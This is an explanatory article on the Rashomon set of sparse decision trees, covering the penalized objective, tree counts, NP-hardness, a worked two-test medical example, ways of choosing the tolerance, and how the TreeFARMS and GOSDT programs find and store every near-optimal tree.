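# Enumerating near-optimal sparse decision trees and comparing how they behave

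## What the Rashomon set of sparse decision trees is

The Rashomon set of sparse decision trees is the collection of all small decision trees that fit a data set almost as well as the best one. Machine learning software normally returns a single model, but on most data sets a great many small trees score within a few per cent of one another. These trees may classify the same person differently or rely on different measurements. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gave the first method for listing every tree in such a set on real data.

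A decision tree sorts cases with yes/no questions. Each internal node holds one question about a case, such as whether a blood test came back positive, and the answer determines which of two branches the case follows. Each path ends at a leaf, which holds the predicted label. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions on any path from the top node, the root, to a leaf. The features of the data are the yes/no facts that the questions use. A measurement such as age must be converted into one or more of these features ("over 50?") before this kind of tree can use it. A sparse tree is a tree with few leaves.

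Small trees are appealing because a person can read one and check why it produced a given label. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. Recht (2026), in *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, recalls that even using a decision tree was controversial among statisticians at the time.

### Greedy trees and optimal trees

Most software grows decision trees greedily. The algorithm starts with all the training cases at the root, tries every feature, and splits on the one that best separates the labels. It repeats this within each of the two resulting groups, and so on down the tree, then usually prunes some branches at the end. CART, which Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984, and Ross Quinlan's C4.5 both work this way.

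A greedy algorithm never revises an earlier split. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) point out in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that one poor split near the root can require many more lower down to repair it. Suppose that people are ill exactly when one of two tests is positive and the other negative, and that all four combinations of results are equally common. Neither test alone improves on guessing, so a greedy algorithm may split on a useless third feature instead, even though the two tests together classify everyone correctly. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) note in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that greedy trees can be arbitrarily larger than the best ones.

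*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Cynthia Rudin and five co-authors, illustrates the gap between greedy and optimal trees on Monk 2, a classic benchmark. CART grew a tree with 16 leaves that correctly classified 75.74% of the training cases and 69.44% of the test cases. GOSDT, which searches for the optimal tree, found one with 9 leaves that correctly classified 81.07% of the training cases and 73.15% of the test cases. The survey adds that the user of a greedy tree cannot tell how large the gap is. If the tree predicts badly, it may be because no small tree predicts well or because the search missed a better one.

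The Rashomon set contains the sparse decision trees that are almost as good as the best one, so we can't tell which trees belong to it until we know how good the best tree is.

### The objective and the definition of the set

To rank trees one needs a score. Hu and colleagues used one that adds a charge for size to the error rate, and later work on Rashomon sets has kept it. For a tree t and n training cases, the objective is

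Obj(t) = (number of misclassified training cases) / n + λ × (number of leaves of t),

and lower is better. The leaf penalty λ is the price of one leaf, expressed as a share of the training cases. With λ = 0.01, a leaf costs as much as misclassifying one case in a hundred, so an extra leaf lowers the objective only if it removes more errors than that. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, multiply the whole expression by n and count in cases. Their penalty is γ = λn, which they restrict to whole numbers so that the computer never has to compare rounded decimals.

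Now fix a depth limit d, a leaf penalty λ and a tolerance ε, and let t* be a tree with the lowest objective among all trees of depth at most d. The threshold is

θ = (1 + ε) × Obj(t*),

and the Rashomon set consists of every tree t with depth at most d and Obj(t) ≤ θ. Arslan and colleagues state the definition in this form. Xin and colleagues allow any reference tree in the place of t*, but normally take the best one.

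The tolerance ε is a fraction of the best objective, not a number of percentage points of accuracy. If the best objective is 0.20, then ε = 0.10 admits trees with objectives up to 0.22, and the extra 0.02 can come from errors, leaves or a mixture. The objective is computed on the training cases alone, so membership in the set means that a tree fits those cases nearly as well as any tree of its kind can. Finding out how well it predicts new cases requires separate data.

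### Where the name comes from

In the Japanese film *Rashomon*, four people witness an incident that leaves one person dead. In court, they report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. Breiman borrowed the title to describe how, in data analysis, a class of models often contains "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error.

Breiman's simplest illustration is a linear regression with 30 candidate variables, of which the analyst wants to keep five. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them. Analysts usually report the choice with the lowest error, but many others may come within one per cent of it. Breiman wrote out three equations to show what such near-ties could look like. No variable appears in all three, and only one appears in two. A reader would draw a different conclusion from each equation about which variables matter.

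He found the same thing with trees. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training cases and regrew the tree, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman criticized statisticians who fit one model to the data and then drew conclusions about nature from its coefficients. Rudin (2025) restates the problem in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*: if many different models are equally good, the analyst cannot determine which of them generated the data. Breiman favoured combining many models by voting. His random forests did that with trees and predicted very well, but he graded them F for interpretability, since nobody can follow the votes of a hundred trees at once. Work on the Rashomon set instead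 keeps the trees separate and small enough to read, and tries to list them all.

In his experiment with trees, Breiman changed the data slightly and saw the tree change. The modern definition of the Rashomon set instead uses one fixed data set, so all the trees in the set are compared on the same cases.

### How many trees there are

Listing the set by brute force would mean scoring every tree within the depth limit, so it helps to know how many there are. Let N(d, p) be the number of trees of depth at most d that p yes/no features allow, ignoring for the moment which label each leaf carries. With no depth left, the only possibility is a leaf:

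N(0, p) = 1.

With depth left, the tree is either a single leaf or a question about one of the p features with a subtree on each side. Each subtree has one level less to work with. It also has one feature less, because repeating a question further down the same path separates nothing. The two subtrees vary independently of each other, so their numbers multiply:

N(d, p) = 1 + p × N(d−1, p−1)².

For depth 4 and 20 features, the calculation starts at depth 1, where N(1, 17) = 1 + 17 = 18. Then N(2, 18) = 1 + 18 × 18² = 5,833, and N(3, 19) = 1 + 19 × 5,833² = 646,453,892. Finally, N(4, 20) ≈ 8.4 × 10^18, the figure Heile and colleagues report.

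| Depth limit | Trees with 10 features | Trees with 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 21 |
| 2 | 1,001 | 8,001 |
| 3 | 5,329,001 | 941,192,001 |
| 4 | about 5.6 × 10^13 | about 8.4 × 10^18 |

The number of trees grows so quickly mainly because each extra level squares the previous count, then multiplies it by the number of features. A computer that scored a million trees per second would need about 265,000 years to score every tree counted in the table's last entry. Twenty yes/no features is not many, since a single measurement such as age can supply that number if every reasonable cut point becomes a feature.

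### Why even the best tree is hard to find

Finding an optimal sparse decision tree is NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved this problem in time polynomial in the size of the data would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in the class NP, including many scheduling and routing problems for which decades of effort have produced none. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no such algorithm exists. The huge number of candidate trees is not enough to explain the difficulty, since navigation software quickly finds the shortest of astronomically many routes between two towns.

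The usual reference for NP-completeness is Hyafil and Rivest (1976), *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) observe in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that the 1976 proof concerned trees with more general questions than "does this case have feature j?". For ordinary trees, a short argument from the set cover problem proves hardness and shows where the difficulty comes from.

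In the set cover problem, we have a collection of sets that together contain all of m elements, and we want the smallest number of those sets that still contain them all. We can turn this into a medical data set with one ill patient for each element and one feature for each set, where a patient has a feature if their element belongs to that set. We then add one healthy patient who has none of the features. In a tree that classifies everyone correctly, the answer to every question on the healthy patient's path is no. Every ill patient must leave this path somewhere, or they would end in the same leaf as the healthy patient, and they can leave only if they have a feature tested on the path. The features on the path therefore form a set cover. Conversely, a cover of k sets gives an error-free tree with k questions in a row and k + 1 leaves.

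So the smallest error-free tree has exactly one leaf more than the smallest cover has sets. If the total penalty for that tree's leaves is less than the penalty for one error, and the depth limit allows a tree that deep, then this tree has the best objective. Anyone who could always find the best tree quickly could therefore solve set cover quickly too.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) proved in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that learning a decision tree remains NP-hard even if the tree may be larger than necessary by any constant factor and the algorithm may request the correct label for any input.

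These theorems cover the worst case, in which the number of features and the size of the tree grow without limit. Kobourov, Löffler and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Dimensions on the Complexity of Computing Decision Trees*, showed that for a fixed number of features p, finding the smallest error-free tree for n cases takes time of order n^(2p+1) × p. This is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows by 2 with each added feature. Limiting the depth also helps, because the number of possible trees is then polynomial in p, with degree 15 at depth 4. In practice, the search is faster than either bound suggests. According to Arslan and colleagues, recent methods typically find optimal trees of limited size on real data sets within seconds. Listing the whole Rashomon set takes more work, because it requires finding all the near-optimal trees as well as the best one.

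### One hundred patients and two tests

A small invented data set shows what such a list can contain. It has 100 patients, half of them ill, and each has taken two tests, F and H.

| Test results | Patients | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and H positive | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Only F positive | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Only H positive | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither positive | 40 | 4 | 36 |

Patients with the same results always end in the same leaf, so no tree can separate the ill from the healthy within a row of the table. The minimum number of errors is therefore 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 18.

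The tree "F" has one question and two leaves, and labels a patient ill if test F is positive. It wrongly labels 9 healthy patients ill (4 from the top row and 5 from the second) and misses 9 ill ones (5 from the third row and 4 from the last), for a total of 18 errors. With λ = 0.01, its objective is 0.18 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.20. The tree "H" has the same objective by symmetry. No tree has a lower one, since a single leaf makes 50 errors and every larger tree has more leaves and still makes at least 18 errors. With a tolerance of ε = 0.10, the threshold is 1.10 × 0.20 = 0.22.

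A tree with 18 errors scores 0.21 if it has three leaves and 0.22 if it has four. The threshold is also 0.22, so the four-leaf tree is still in the set. To count these trees, we can start with those that have F at the root. The question about H can then be added on the positive side only, the negative side only, or both.

Each added question creates one leaf that holds ten patients, five of them ill. This leaf is tied, meaning it makes five errors with either label. If trees that differ only in their labels are counted separately, F at the root gives two trees with a question added on the positive side, two with a question on the negative side, and four with questions on both. H at the root gives another eight. Together with the trees "F" and "H", this makes 18 of the 74 trees possible with two tests and two levels. No others qualify, because reversing the label of any leaf that is not tied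 adds at least 32 errors.

Those 18 trees compute only four different rules. Each rule makes 18 errors, but not the same 18.

| A patient counts as ill if | Trees | Errors | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients labelled ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F is positive | 5 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| H is positive | 5 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| F and H are both positive | 4 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| F or H is positive | 4 | 18 | 4 | 14 |

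What counts as a separate tree depends partly on convention. The procedure of Heile and colleagues considers both labels for every leaf, so it gives the same count of 18. The pseudocode of Xin and colleagues assigns the negative label, here "healthy", to every tied leaf and discards a split if both of its leaves have the same label. For these hundred patients, that leaves four trees: "F", "H" and two versions of F-and-H. This convention doesn't increase the error rate, but it excludes F-or-H, the rule that misses the fewest ill patients.

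Trees with nearly equal objectives can therefore differ in three respects, one of which is structure. Five of the 18 trees compute the rule "F". One of these splits on H at its root and then on F in both branches, so it gives every patient the same label as the two-leaf tree. The difference matters to whoever has to read the tree or pay for the tests, but it doesn't change any patient's diagnosis. A long list of trees may contain few distinct rules, so its length alone is poor evidence that their predictions differ.

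F-and-H and F-or-H give opposite labels to all 20 patients with exactly one positive test, so F-and-H misses 14 ill patients while F-or-H misses only 4. The objective treats both kinds of error alike, so it cannot favour either rule. A clinic that screens for a dangerous but treatable disease would presumably want F-or-H, but F-and-H looks better if the treatment is itself dangerous. Researchers have several measures of how much the members of a set disagree about individual cases. By a simple count, one patient in five here gets a diagnosis that depends on which of these equally accurate rules the clinic uses.

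Trees can also differ in which variables they rely on. The rule "F" depends only on test F, the rule "H" only on test H, and the rules "F and H" and "F or H" on both. A tree can test a variable without relying on it, so listing its tests isn't enough to show which variables it relies on. The version of "F" with H at its root always tests H, but the result of H never changes the label.

Two trees can also rely on different tests even when they make the same predictions on the data. Suppose a third test, G, had given the same result as F for all hundred patients. The trees "F" and "G" would then label every patient the same way. Nothing in the data would favour either tree, but they would disagree on any new patient whose results on F and G differed.

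## Choosing the leaf penalty, the depth limit and the tolerance

The two-test example gave 18 trees because it used a leaf penalty of 0.01, a depth limit of 2 and a tolerance of 0.10. Other settings give different sets of trees for the same hundred patients, and some of those lack a rule that a clinic might want.

### The leaf penalty

If λ rises while the depth limit stays at 2 and the tolerance at 0.10, the trees with more leaves drop out.

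| λ | Best objective | Threshold | Trees in the set | Different rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.209 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.242 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.264 | 2 | 2 |

At λ = 0.03, only the trees "F" and "H" remain. The rule "F or H" misses the fewest ill patients and makes no more errors than either tree, but it needs a third leaf, and the penalty for that leaf now puts it outside the tolerance.

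A low penalty lets many trees with useless leaves, which remove no errors, into the set. The slack is the difference between the threshold and the best objective. Each useless leaf adds λ to the objective, so a tree in the set can have at most slack / λ of them. In the example, this is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. Only 6 of the 18 trees are the smallest for their rule: "F", "H", two three-leaf versions of F-and-H and two of F-or-H. The other 12 have one or two extra leaves.

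On real data, useless leaves can greatly increase the number of near-optimal trees. Xin and colleagues worked with COMPAS, a data set on 6,907 people used to predict who is arrested within two years of release. With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.10, they found about 265,000 trees. With λ = 0.005 and ε = 0.15, there were about 10^12, too many to store one by one. If the best objective is 0.35, for example, the second settings allow ten useless leaves (0.15 × 0.35 / 0.005 = 10.5), which can be added in a great many places.

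The PyPI documentation page for TreeFARMS, the program Xin and colleagues wrote to list the set, is titled *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees (TreeFARMS)*. It recommends a λ above 1/n, and above 0.02 if speed matters. At λ = 1/n, the penalty for a leaf equals the penalty for one error. Below that, a tree can improve its score by adding a leaf that corrects a single training error, which can easily fit noise. The two-test example, with 100 patients and λ = 0.01, is exactly at this limit.

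### The depth limit

A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so the depth limit excludes large trees, whereas the leaf penalty only worsens their scores. With a limit of 1 and a tolerance of 0.10, the two-test example again keeps only "F" and "H". Raising the tolerance cannot add the combined rules, because both need two questions in a row.

Raising the depth limit can remove trees from the set. In the earlier example, people have a disease exactly when one of two tests is positive and the other negative. At depth 1 no tree beats guessing, so with λ = 0.01 the best objective is 0.51. At depth 2 a four-leaf tree makes no errors and scores 0.04. The threshold falls with the best objective, so every tree from the first set is now far above it and is excluded. Raising the tolerance can only add trees.

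Extra depth also takes more time and memory. Arslan and colleagues ran TreeFARMS on credit data from FICO, with 10,459 cases and 17 features, and chose tolerances that gave between ten and a million trees. At λ = 0.01, going from depth 4 to 5 raised the average time from 5 to 37 seconds and the memory from 1 to 8 gigabytes. At λ = 0.1, the time rose only from 2 to 4 seconds, because a high penalty rules out most deep trees.

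TreeFARMS counts a lone leaf as depth 1, while Heile and colleagues count it as depth 0, so the depth limit in TreeFARMS must be one higher to allow the same trees.

### Three ways to state the tolerance

A tolerance can be multiplicative, additive or absolute. Each sets a threshold on the objective, so one form is easy to convert to another once the best objective is known.

| Kind of tolerance | Threshold | Value in the two-test example |
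|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative (ε) | (1 + ε) × best objective | 0.10 |
| Additive (a) | best objective + a | 0.02 |
| Absolute (θ) | θ itself | 0.22 |

The additive tolerance a is the slack, which equals ε × the best objective. In the whole-case units of Heile and colleagues, the threshold is 22 and the slack is 2.

Papers define the tolerance differently, so a value taken from one can be misread. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, also call their tolerance ε, but theirs is additive. In the two-test example, an additive tolerance of 0.02 admits 18 trees, while a multiplicative tolerance of 0.02 admits 2. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) uses γ for the tolerance and calls a set with an absolute threshold "anchored". Its definitions apply to the loss, with no separate leaf penalty. If such a definition were applied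 to trees and their error rates, useless leaves would not be penalized, and only the depth limit would restrict them.

A multiplicative tolerance allows more slack on data sets where the best objective is larger. A tolerance of 0.10 allows a slack of 0.035 when the best objective is 0.35, but only 0.005 when it is 0.05, which is half the penalty for one leaf if λ = 0.01. An additive tolerance allows the same slack on every data set. An absolute threshold suits a user who knows what performance is acceptable, but no tree qualifies if even the best one falls short of it.

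### How quickly the set grows

The TreeFARMS documentation on PyPI warns that the set grows exponentially with the tolerance, whichever kind is used. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves a related result for much more flexible models, which can change the label of any case without affecting the others. When the number of cases N is large, the size of the set behaves like B^N, where B rises from 1 at zero tolerance to 2 at large tolerances. The theorem does not give a formula for small trees, because they cannot relabel cases one at a time and a fixed set of features allows only a limited number of them, however many cases there are.

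Arslan and colleagues calculated the smallest multiplicative tolerance that yields a given number of trees, with λ = 0.01 and depth 4. Some of their results are below.

| Number of trees | spect | bank | monk1 | hypothyroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
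| 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

A tolerance of ε = 0.16 gives about ten trees on hypothyroid and more than a million on spect, so whether a given ε is small depends on the dataset. The entries in the monk1 column are multiples of one seventh, as expected if the best tree has seven leaves and no errors. Such a tree scores 0.07, and each useless leaf adds 0.01. Much of the growth on monk1 may therefore come from adding useless leaves.

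Because the right tolerance is hard to guess, Arslan and colleagues let the user choose the number of trees instead. This fixes the length of the list, but it gives no reason to think the last tree is about as good as the first.

### A tolerance based on sampling error

One such reason is that we cannot tell from the data which of the two trees is more accurate. The hundred patients are a sample, and another hundred would have given somewhat different error counts.

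When two trees disagree on 20 of the 100 patients, as F-and-H and F-or-H do, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 20. If we score each patient +1 when only the first tree is wrong, −1 when only the second is, and 0 otherwise, the average score is the first tree's error rate minus the second's. If the trees are equally accurate, the variance of a single score is 20/100 = 0.2, and the standard error of the average is √(0.2/100) ≈ 0.045.

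So a difference of 0.045 between these trees would be unremarkable, and the example's slack of 0.02 is conservative. A slack of 0.045 would correspond to ε ≈ 0.22. This wider tolerance would add no trees, because the next tree to enter, a single leaf with 50 errors, needs ε = 1.55.

*Rashomon Capacity* (2022) suggests a similar approach, setting the threshold at the upper end of a confidence interval around the smallest observed loss. This is simpler, but it ignores how often two models disagree. A gap of 0.08 is less than two standard errors for trees that disagree on 20 of 100 patients, but almost three for trees that disagree on only 8, which is much stronger evidence that one tree is better. Both calculations also treat the best tree as if someone had picked it in advance. The algorithm picked it because it did well on these same cases, so its observed error rate is probably too low.

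The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. With 10,000 patients and the same share of disagreement, it is 0.0045, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.022 when the best objective is 0.20. Heile and colleagues use ε = 0.03 on data sets with up to 11 million cases, where sampling error is far too small to justify that tolerance. The justification there has to be that the user would accept a slightly worse objective in return for a tree that is fairer or easier to use.

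### A tolerance based on removed cases

Another way to choose the tolerance is to ask which trees would have been best if some cases had been missing. This matters when a few patients may have faulty records, or when a hospital wants to know how much its results depend on one small group. Xin and colleagues proved two theorems that link the tolerance to the effect of removing cases.

Let K be the group of removed cases and |K| its size. Theorem 5.3 says that the best tree for the remaining cases belongs to the Rashomon set of the full data if

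ε ≥ 2|K| / (n × Obj(t*)).

The proof uses the fact that removing |K| of n cases changes the objective of any fixed tree by at most |K|/n. On the reduced data, the objective of the old best tree t* is therefore at most Obj(t*) + |K|/n, and the new best tree's objective is, by definition, no higher. Restoring the cases raises the new tree's objective by at most another |K|/n, so on the full data it is within 2|K|/n of Obj(t*). Dividing 2|K|/n by Obj(t*) gives a multiplicative tolerance.

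For one patient removed from the two-test example, the condition is ε ≥ 2 / (100 × 0.20) = 0.10. The tolerance of 0.10 is just enough to guarantee that the set contains the best tree whichever patient is removed. Because the condition covers the worst case, a smaller tolerance is often enough. Here, the best tree is still "F" or "H" whichever patient is removed, and both would be in the set even at ε = 0.

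Theorem 5.4 extends the guarantee from the best tree to the near-optimal ones. Every tree within a tolerance ε′ on the reduced data belongs to the full-data set if

ε ≥ ε′ + (2 + ε′)|K| / (n × Obj(t*)).

With ε′ = 0, this is the condition of Theorem 5.3. In the example, capturing all trees within 5% of the best after removing one patient requires ε ≥ 0.05 + 2.05/20 ≈ 0.153. A single list, if long enough, works for every possible group of a given size, so one can find the good trees after removing a particular group by rescoring the trees on the list, without a new search.

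Xin and colleagues tested how removing samples affected each tree's objective, using survey data on coupons for expensive restaurants with 1,417 cases. In one test they removed 1% of the samples from people who often visited expensive restaurants, and in another they removed 1% of the samples from people with an income of at least $12,500. The trees' objectives before and after the removal were highly correlated, and trees that did well on the full data usually still did well, although the best tree could change.

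The paper concludes that near-optimal sparse trees are robust to shifts in the sample, but its experiment supports this only for very small shifts. By the argument behind Theorem 5.3, removing 1% of the cases cannot change any tree's objective by more than 0.01, so we should expect a strong correlation. A hospital that wants to use a tree on patients from another city faces a much larger shift.

### Performance on new cases

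Neither approach measures how well the trees predict new cases. Membership in the set depends only on the training cases, so a tree can qualify by fitting noise in those cases, and a tree that narrowly misses the threshold may do better on new patients.

Nguyen and colleagues choose the tolerance using test cases that played no part in building the set of trees. They listed trees for a random 20% of Bar-7, a survey of whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, and measured the trees' average accuracy on test cases. Average accuracy rose as the additive tolerance increased to 0.016, then fell, so the trees with the best training scores were not, on average, the best predictors. The value 0.016 comes from one split of one data set and has no wider significance, but anyone with enough data can repeat the procedure. When there are too few labelled cases to set some aside, Nguyen and colleagues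 advise a tolerance slightly larger than the initial data suggest. Cases used to choose the tolerance can no longer give an unbiased estimate of accuracy, so a final check needs another group of cases.

### Signs of a bad setting

An empty set means an absolute threshold is below the best objective. A set with one tree may mean the tolerance is smaller than the smallest increase in the objective that any change to the tree would cause. On a data set of congressional voting records, Xin and colleagues found only one tree even at ε = 0.15. When the best objective is low, one extra leaf can raise it by more than 15%, so finding only one tree does not show that the data support a single explanation.

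The best tree may also be a single leaf, which gives everyone the same label. In the two-test example, this happens once λ exceeds 0.32. It can also happen at moderate penalties if one label is much more common than the other. In one experiment, Xin and colleagues found that a single leaf had the best objective, while a tree with six leaves had the best balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight. A lower λ may help here, but the main problem may be that the objective doesn't weight the classes equally.

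If the program runs out of memory, the settings admit too many trees or the search has too many features. Heile and colleagues report that TreeFARMS frequently exhausted 200 gigabytes at depth 5, even with λ = 0.02 and ε = 0.03. Raising the penalty, lowering the depth limit, or using fewer cut points for each measurement reduces the work.

A set enlarged by redundant splits is harder to notice, because the program finishes and the long list seems to offer many alternatives. Both TreeFARMS and the program of Arslan and colleagues can leave out trivial extensions, which are splits whose two leaves have the same label. In the two-test example, this cuts the 18 trees to 8, if a tied leaf may still take either label. Two of the 8 are still larger than necessary. One of them is the version of "F" with H at its root, which remains because none of its splits has two leaves with the same label.

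A more reliable test is to group the trees by the labels they give to the cases and count the groups. Nguyen and colleagues did this and found that a larger tolerance added many trees but left the number of groups fairly stable. If that happens, raising the tolerance further mostly adds trees that label the cases the same way as trees already in the set.

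## Listing every near-optimal tree exactly

The programs TreeFARMS (Xin and colleagues) and SORTD (Arslan and colleagues) list the Rashomon set without scoring every possible tree. Each first finds the best tree, then finds the other trees within the threshold.

Both programs need yes/no features, so their lists are complete only for the cut points the user chose. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first exact method that uses the order of continuous values.

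### Finding the best tree

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) describes GOSDT, a program that combines dynamic programming with branch and bound. TreeFARMS is a modified version of GOSDT.

Dynamic programming breaks a problem into smaller ones, solves each of them once and reuses the answers. For decision trees, a subproblem consists of the training cases that reach one node, together with the depth still available below it. The best tree for a subproblem is either a leaf or a question with the best possible subtree on each side. The two sides have no cases in common, and their errors and leaf penalties simply add up, so the program can solve each side separately. In whole cases, where one leaf costs γ, the lowest objective for a group of patients S with d levels left is

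best(S, d) = min { γ + min(ill in S, healthy in S), min over j of [best(S with j, d−1) + best(S without j, d−1)] }.

The first term is the objective value of a leaf with the more common label, and the second is the objective value of splitting on the best question j. With no depth left, only the first term applies.

With 20 features and a depth limit of 4, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees but at most 87,441 subproblems. A subproblem depends only on which features were tested to reach it and the results, and there are 87,441 ways to choose up to four of the 20 features and a result for each. The real number is often lower because different tests can select the same cases. If test G gave the same result as test F for every patient, "F positive" and "G positive" would be the same subproblem. GOSDT detects such repeats because it identifies a subproblem by its cases. An earlier program, DL8.5,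 identified a subproblem by the test results that led to it, so it could solve the same one several times.

Branch and bound saves further work by skipping subproblems that cannot affect the result. For each subproblem, GOSDT keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best objective value. The upper bound starts at the objective value of a single leaf. The lower bound starts at one leaf penalty plus the unavoidable errors, which arise when cases have identical features but different labels.

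In the two-test example with γ = 1, the full group of 100 patients has a lower bound of 1 + 18 = 19 and an upper bound of 1 + 50 = 51. Splitting on F gives two groups of 50. In each group, a single leaf makes 9 errors and no tree can make fewer, so both bounds are 1 + 9 = 10 and GOSDT can stop searching that group. The split on F therefore has an objective of 20, as does the split on H. This proves that 20 is the best objective, without GOSDT considering any further splits.

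On larger problems, the two bounds start further apart and move closer as the program works on the smaller groups. GOSDT uses a dependency graph to record which subproblems depend on which others. When a bound improves, GOSDT updates the bounds of the larger groups that depend on it before starting new subproblems. The search ends when the two bounds for the full data set meet. If the user stops it earlier, the gap between them shows how far the current tree can be from the best one.

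GOSDT also uses the bounds to discard splits. Suppose the best tree so far has an objective of 20, and the two sides of some other split have lower bounds of 12 and 9. Any tree with that split has an objective of at least 21, so GOSDT drops the split without solving either side.

### Keeping the near-optimal trees

If the threshold is 22, the split that GOSDT just dropped might still lead to a member of the Rashomon set. TreeFARMS therefore runs the search twice. The first run finds the best objective, which gives the threshold θ. The second run uses this fixed threshold in place of the best score found so far, so it discards a split only if the split cannot lead to any tree within the threshold. TreeFARMS also has to keep splits whose lower bound equals θ, because a tree exactly at the threshold belongs to the set, whereas GOSDT can discard a split whose lower bound equals the best score,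 since a second tree with that score is no improvement.

Xin and colleagues also switched off two of GOSDT's rules, which prevent splits that cannot remove enough errors to offset the penalty for the extra leaf. These rules are safe for finding one best tree, because undoing such a split never makes the objective worse. But they can exclude trees that are only slightly worse than the best. In the two-test example, asking about H after F removes no errors and adds one leaf. The rules would keep only the trees "F" and "H" and discard the other 16.

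TreeFARMS uses three bounds that never exclude a tree in the near-optimal set. They apply to partial trees, in which some leaves are final and the program may still split the others.

The basic bound for a partial tree is the number of errors in its final leaves plus the penalty for all its current leaves. Growing the tree does not change the final leaves and can only increase the total number of leaves, so no tree grown from it can score below the bound. For example, suppose a partial tree splits on F at its root and has a final leaf that labels the F-positive patients healthy. That leaf makes 41 errors, and the penalty for the two leaves is 2, so the bound is 43. The program can drop this partial tree without looking at the F-negative patients.

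The equivalent-points bound adds the unavoidable errors in the unfinished leaves to the basic bound. If the F-positive leaf has the label "ill" instead, the basic bound is 9 + 2 = 11. Another nine errors are unavoidable among the F-negative patients, so the equivalent-points bound is 11 + 9 = 20. This bound is safe because patients with identical features end up in the same leaf however the tree grows. TreeFARMS also adds up this bound for the two sides of a split and discards the split if the sum exceeds θ. When there are so many features that few cases are identical, few errors are unavoidable and the bound is weaker.

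The look-ahead bound determines whether a tree can grow further. Growth adds at least one leaf, so if the equivalent-points bound plus one leaf penalty exceeds θ, no larger version of the tree can qualify. A four-leaf tree with a bound of 22 cannot grow, because 22 + 1 = 23 exceeds θ, but the tree itself can still belong to the set.

Xin and colleagues mapped the near-optimal trees for Monk 2 and found many different root questions. Even the ten best trees differed widely in structure. Considering only trees with the same root question as the best tree would therefore miss many members of the set, although it would save much more work.

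### Building trees from their parts

The search produces a graph of the subproblems that can occur in good trees. TreeFARMS then extracts the trees from this graph, using a budget for each subproblem. The budget is the highest objective a subtree can have while the whole tree stays within the threshold θ. For the full data set, the budget is θ.

TreeFARMS records a single leaf if it fits the budget, then tries each question in turn. For each side of a split, it subtracts the other side's lower bound from the budget and repeats the procedure with what remains. Finally, it pairs the subtrees from one side with those from the other and keeps every pair whose total is within the budget.

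In the two-test example, the budget for the full data set is 22, so a single leaf, which costs 51, exceeds it. After a split on F, each side has a lower bound of 10, which leaves a budget of 12 for the other. Among the F-positive patients, a single leaf labelled "ill" costs 10. If the subtree splits on H instead, the leaf for patients with two positive tests costs 5 (one leaf and 4 errors) and the leaf for those with only F positive costs 6 (one leaf and 5 errors), for a total of 11. Either label gives 5 errors in the second leaf, so two subtrees cost 11. The F-negative patients also have one subtree that costs 10 and two that cost 11.

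| F-positive side | F-negative side | Objective of the tree | Number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (one subtree) | 10 (one subtree) | 20 | 1 |
| 10 (one subtree) | 11 (two subtrees) | 21 | 2 |
| 11 (two subtrees) | 10 (one subtree) | 21 | 2 |
| 11 (two subtrees) | 11 (two subtrees) | 22 | 4 |

The split on F therefore gives 1 tree at 20, 4 at 21 and 4 at 22. The split on H gives the same numbers, for a total of 18 trees.

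TreeFARMS has to check the total for each pair because each side's budget is calculated as if the other side used the subtree with the lowest objective. With a threshold of 21, each side would have a budget of 11, so all three subtrees would still fit on both sides, but the four pairs that total 22 would exceed the threshold.

### Storing and sampling the trees

Listing millions of trees one by one takes a lot of memory. Xin and colleagues avoid this with a data structure called the Model Set, which has one entry for each combination of a subproblem and an objective. Each entry contains the leaf with that objective, if there is one. For each possible question, it also lists the pairs of smaller entries whose objectives add up to its own.

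In the two-test example, the F-positive patients have one entry at 10 and another at 11, and the entry at 11 stands for two subtrees. The full data set has entries at 20, 21 and 22, which stand for 2, 8 and 8 trees respectively. The patients with two positive tests can appear below a split on F or a split on H, but the Model Set stores their entry only once, and all larger trees refer to it.

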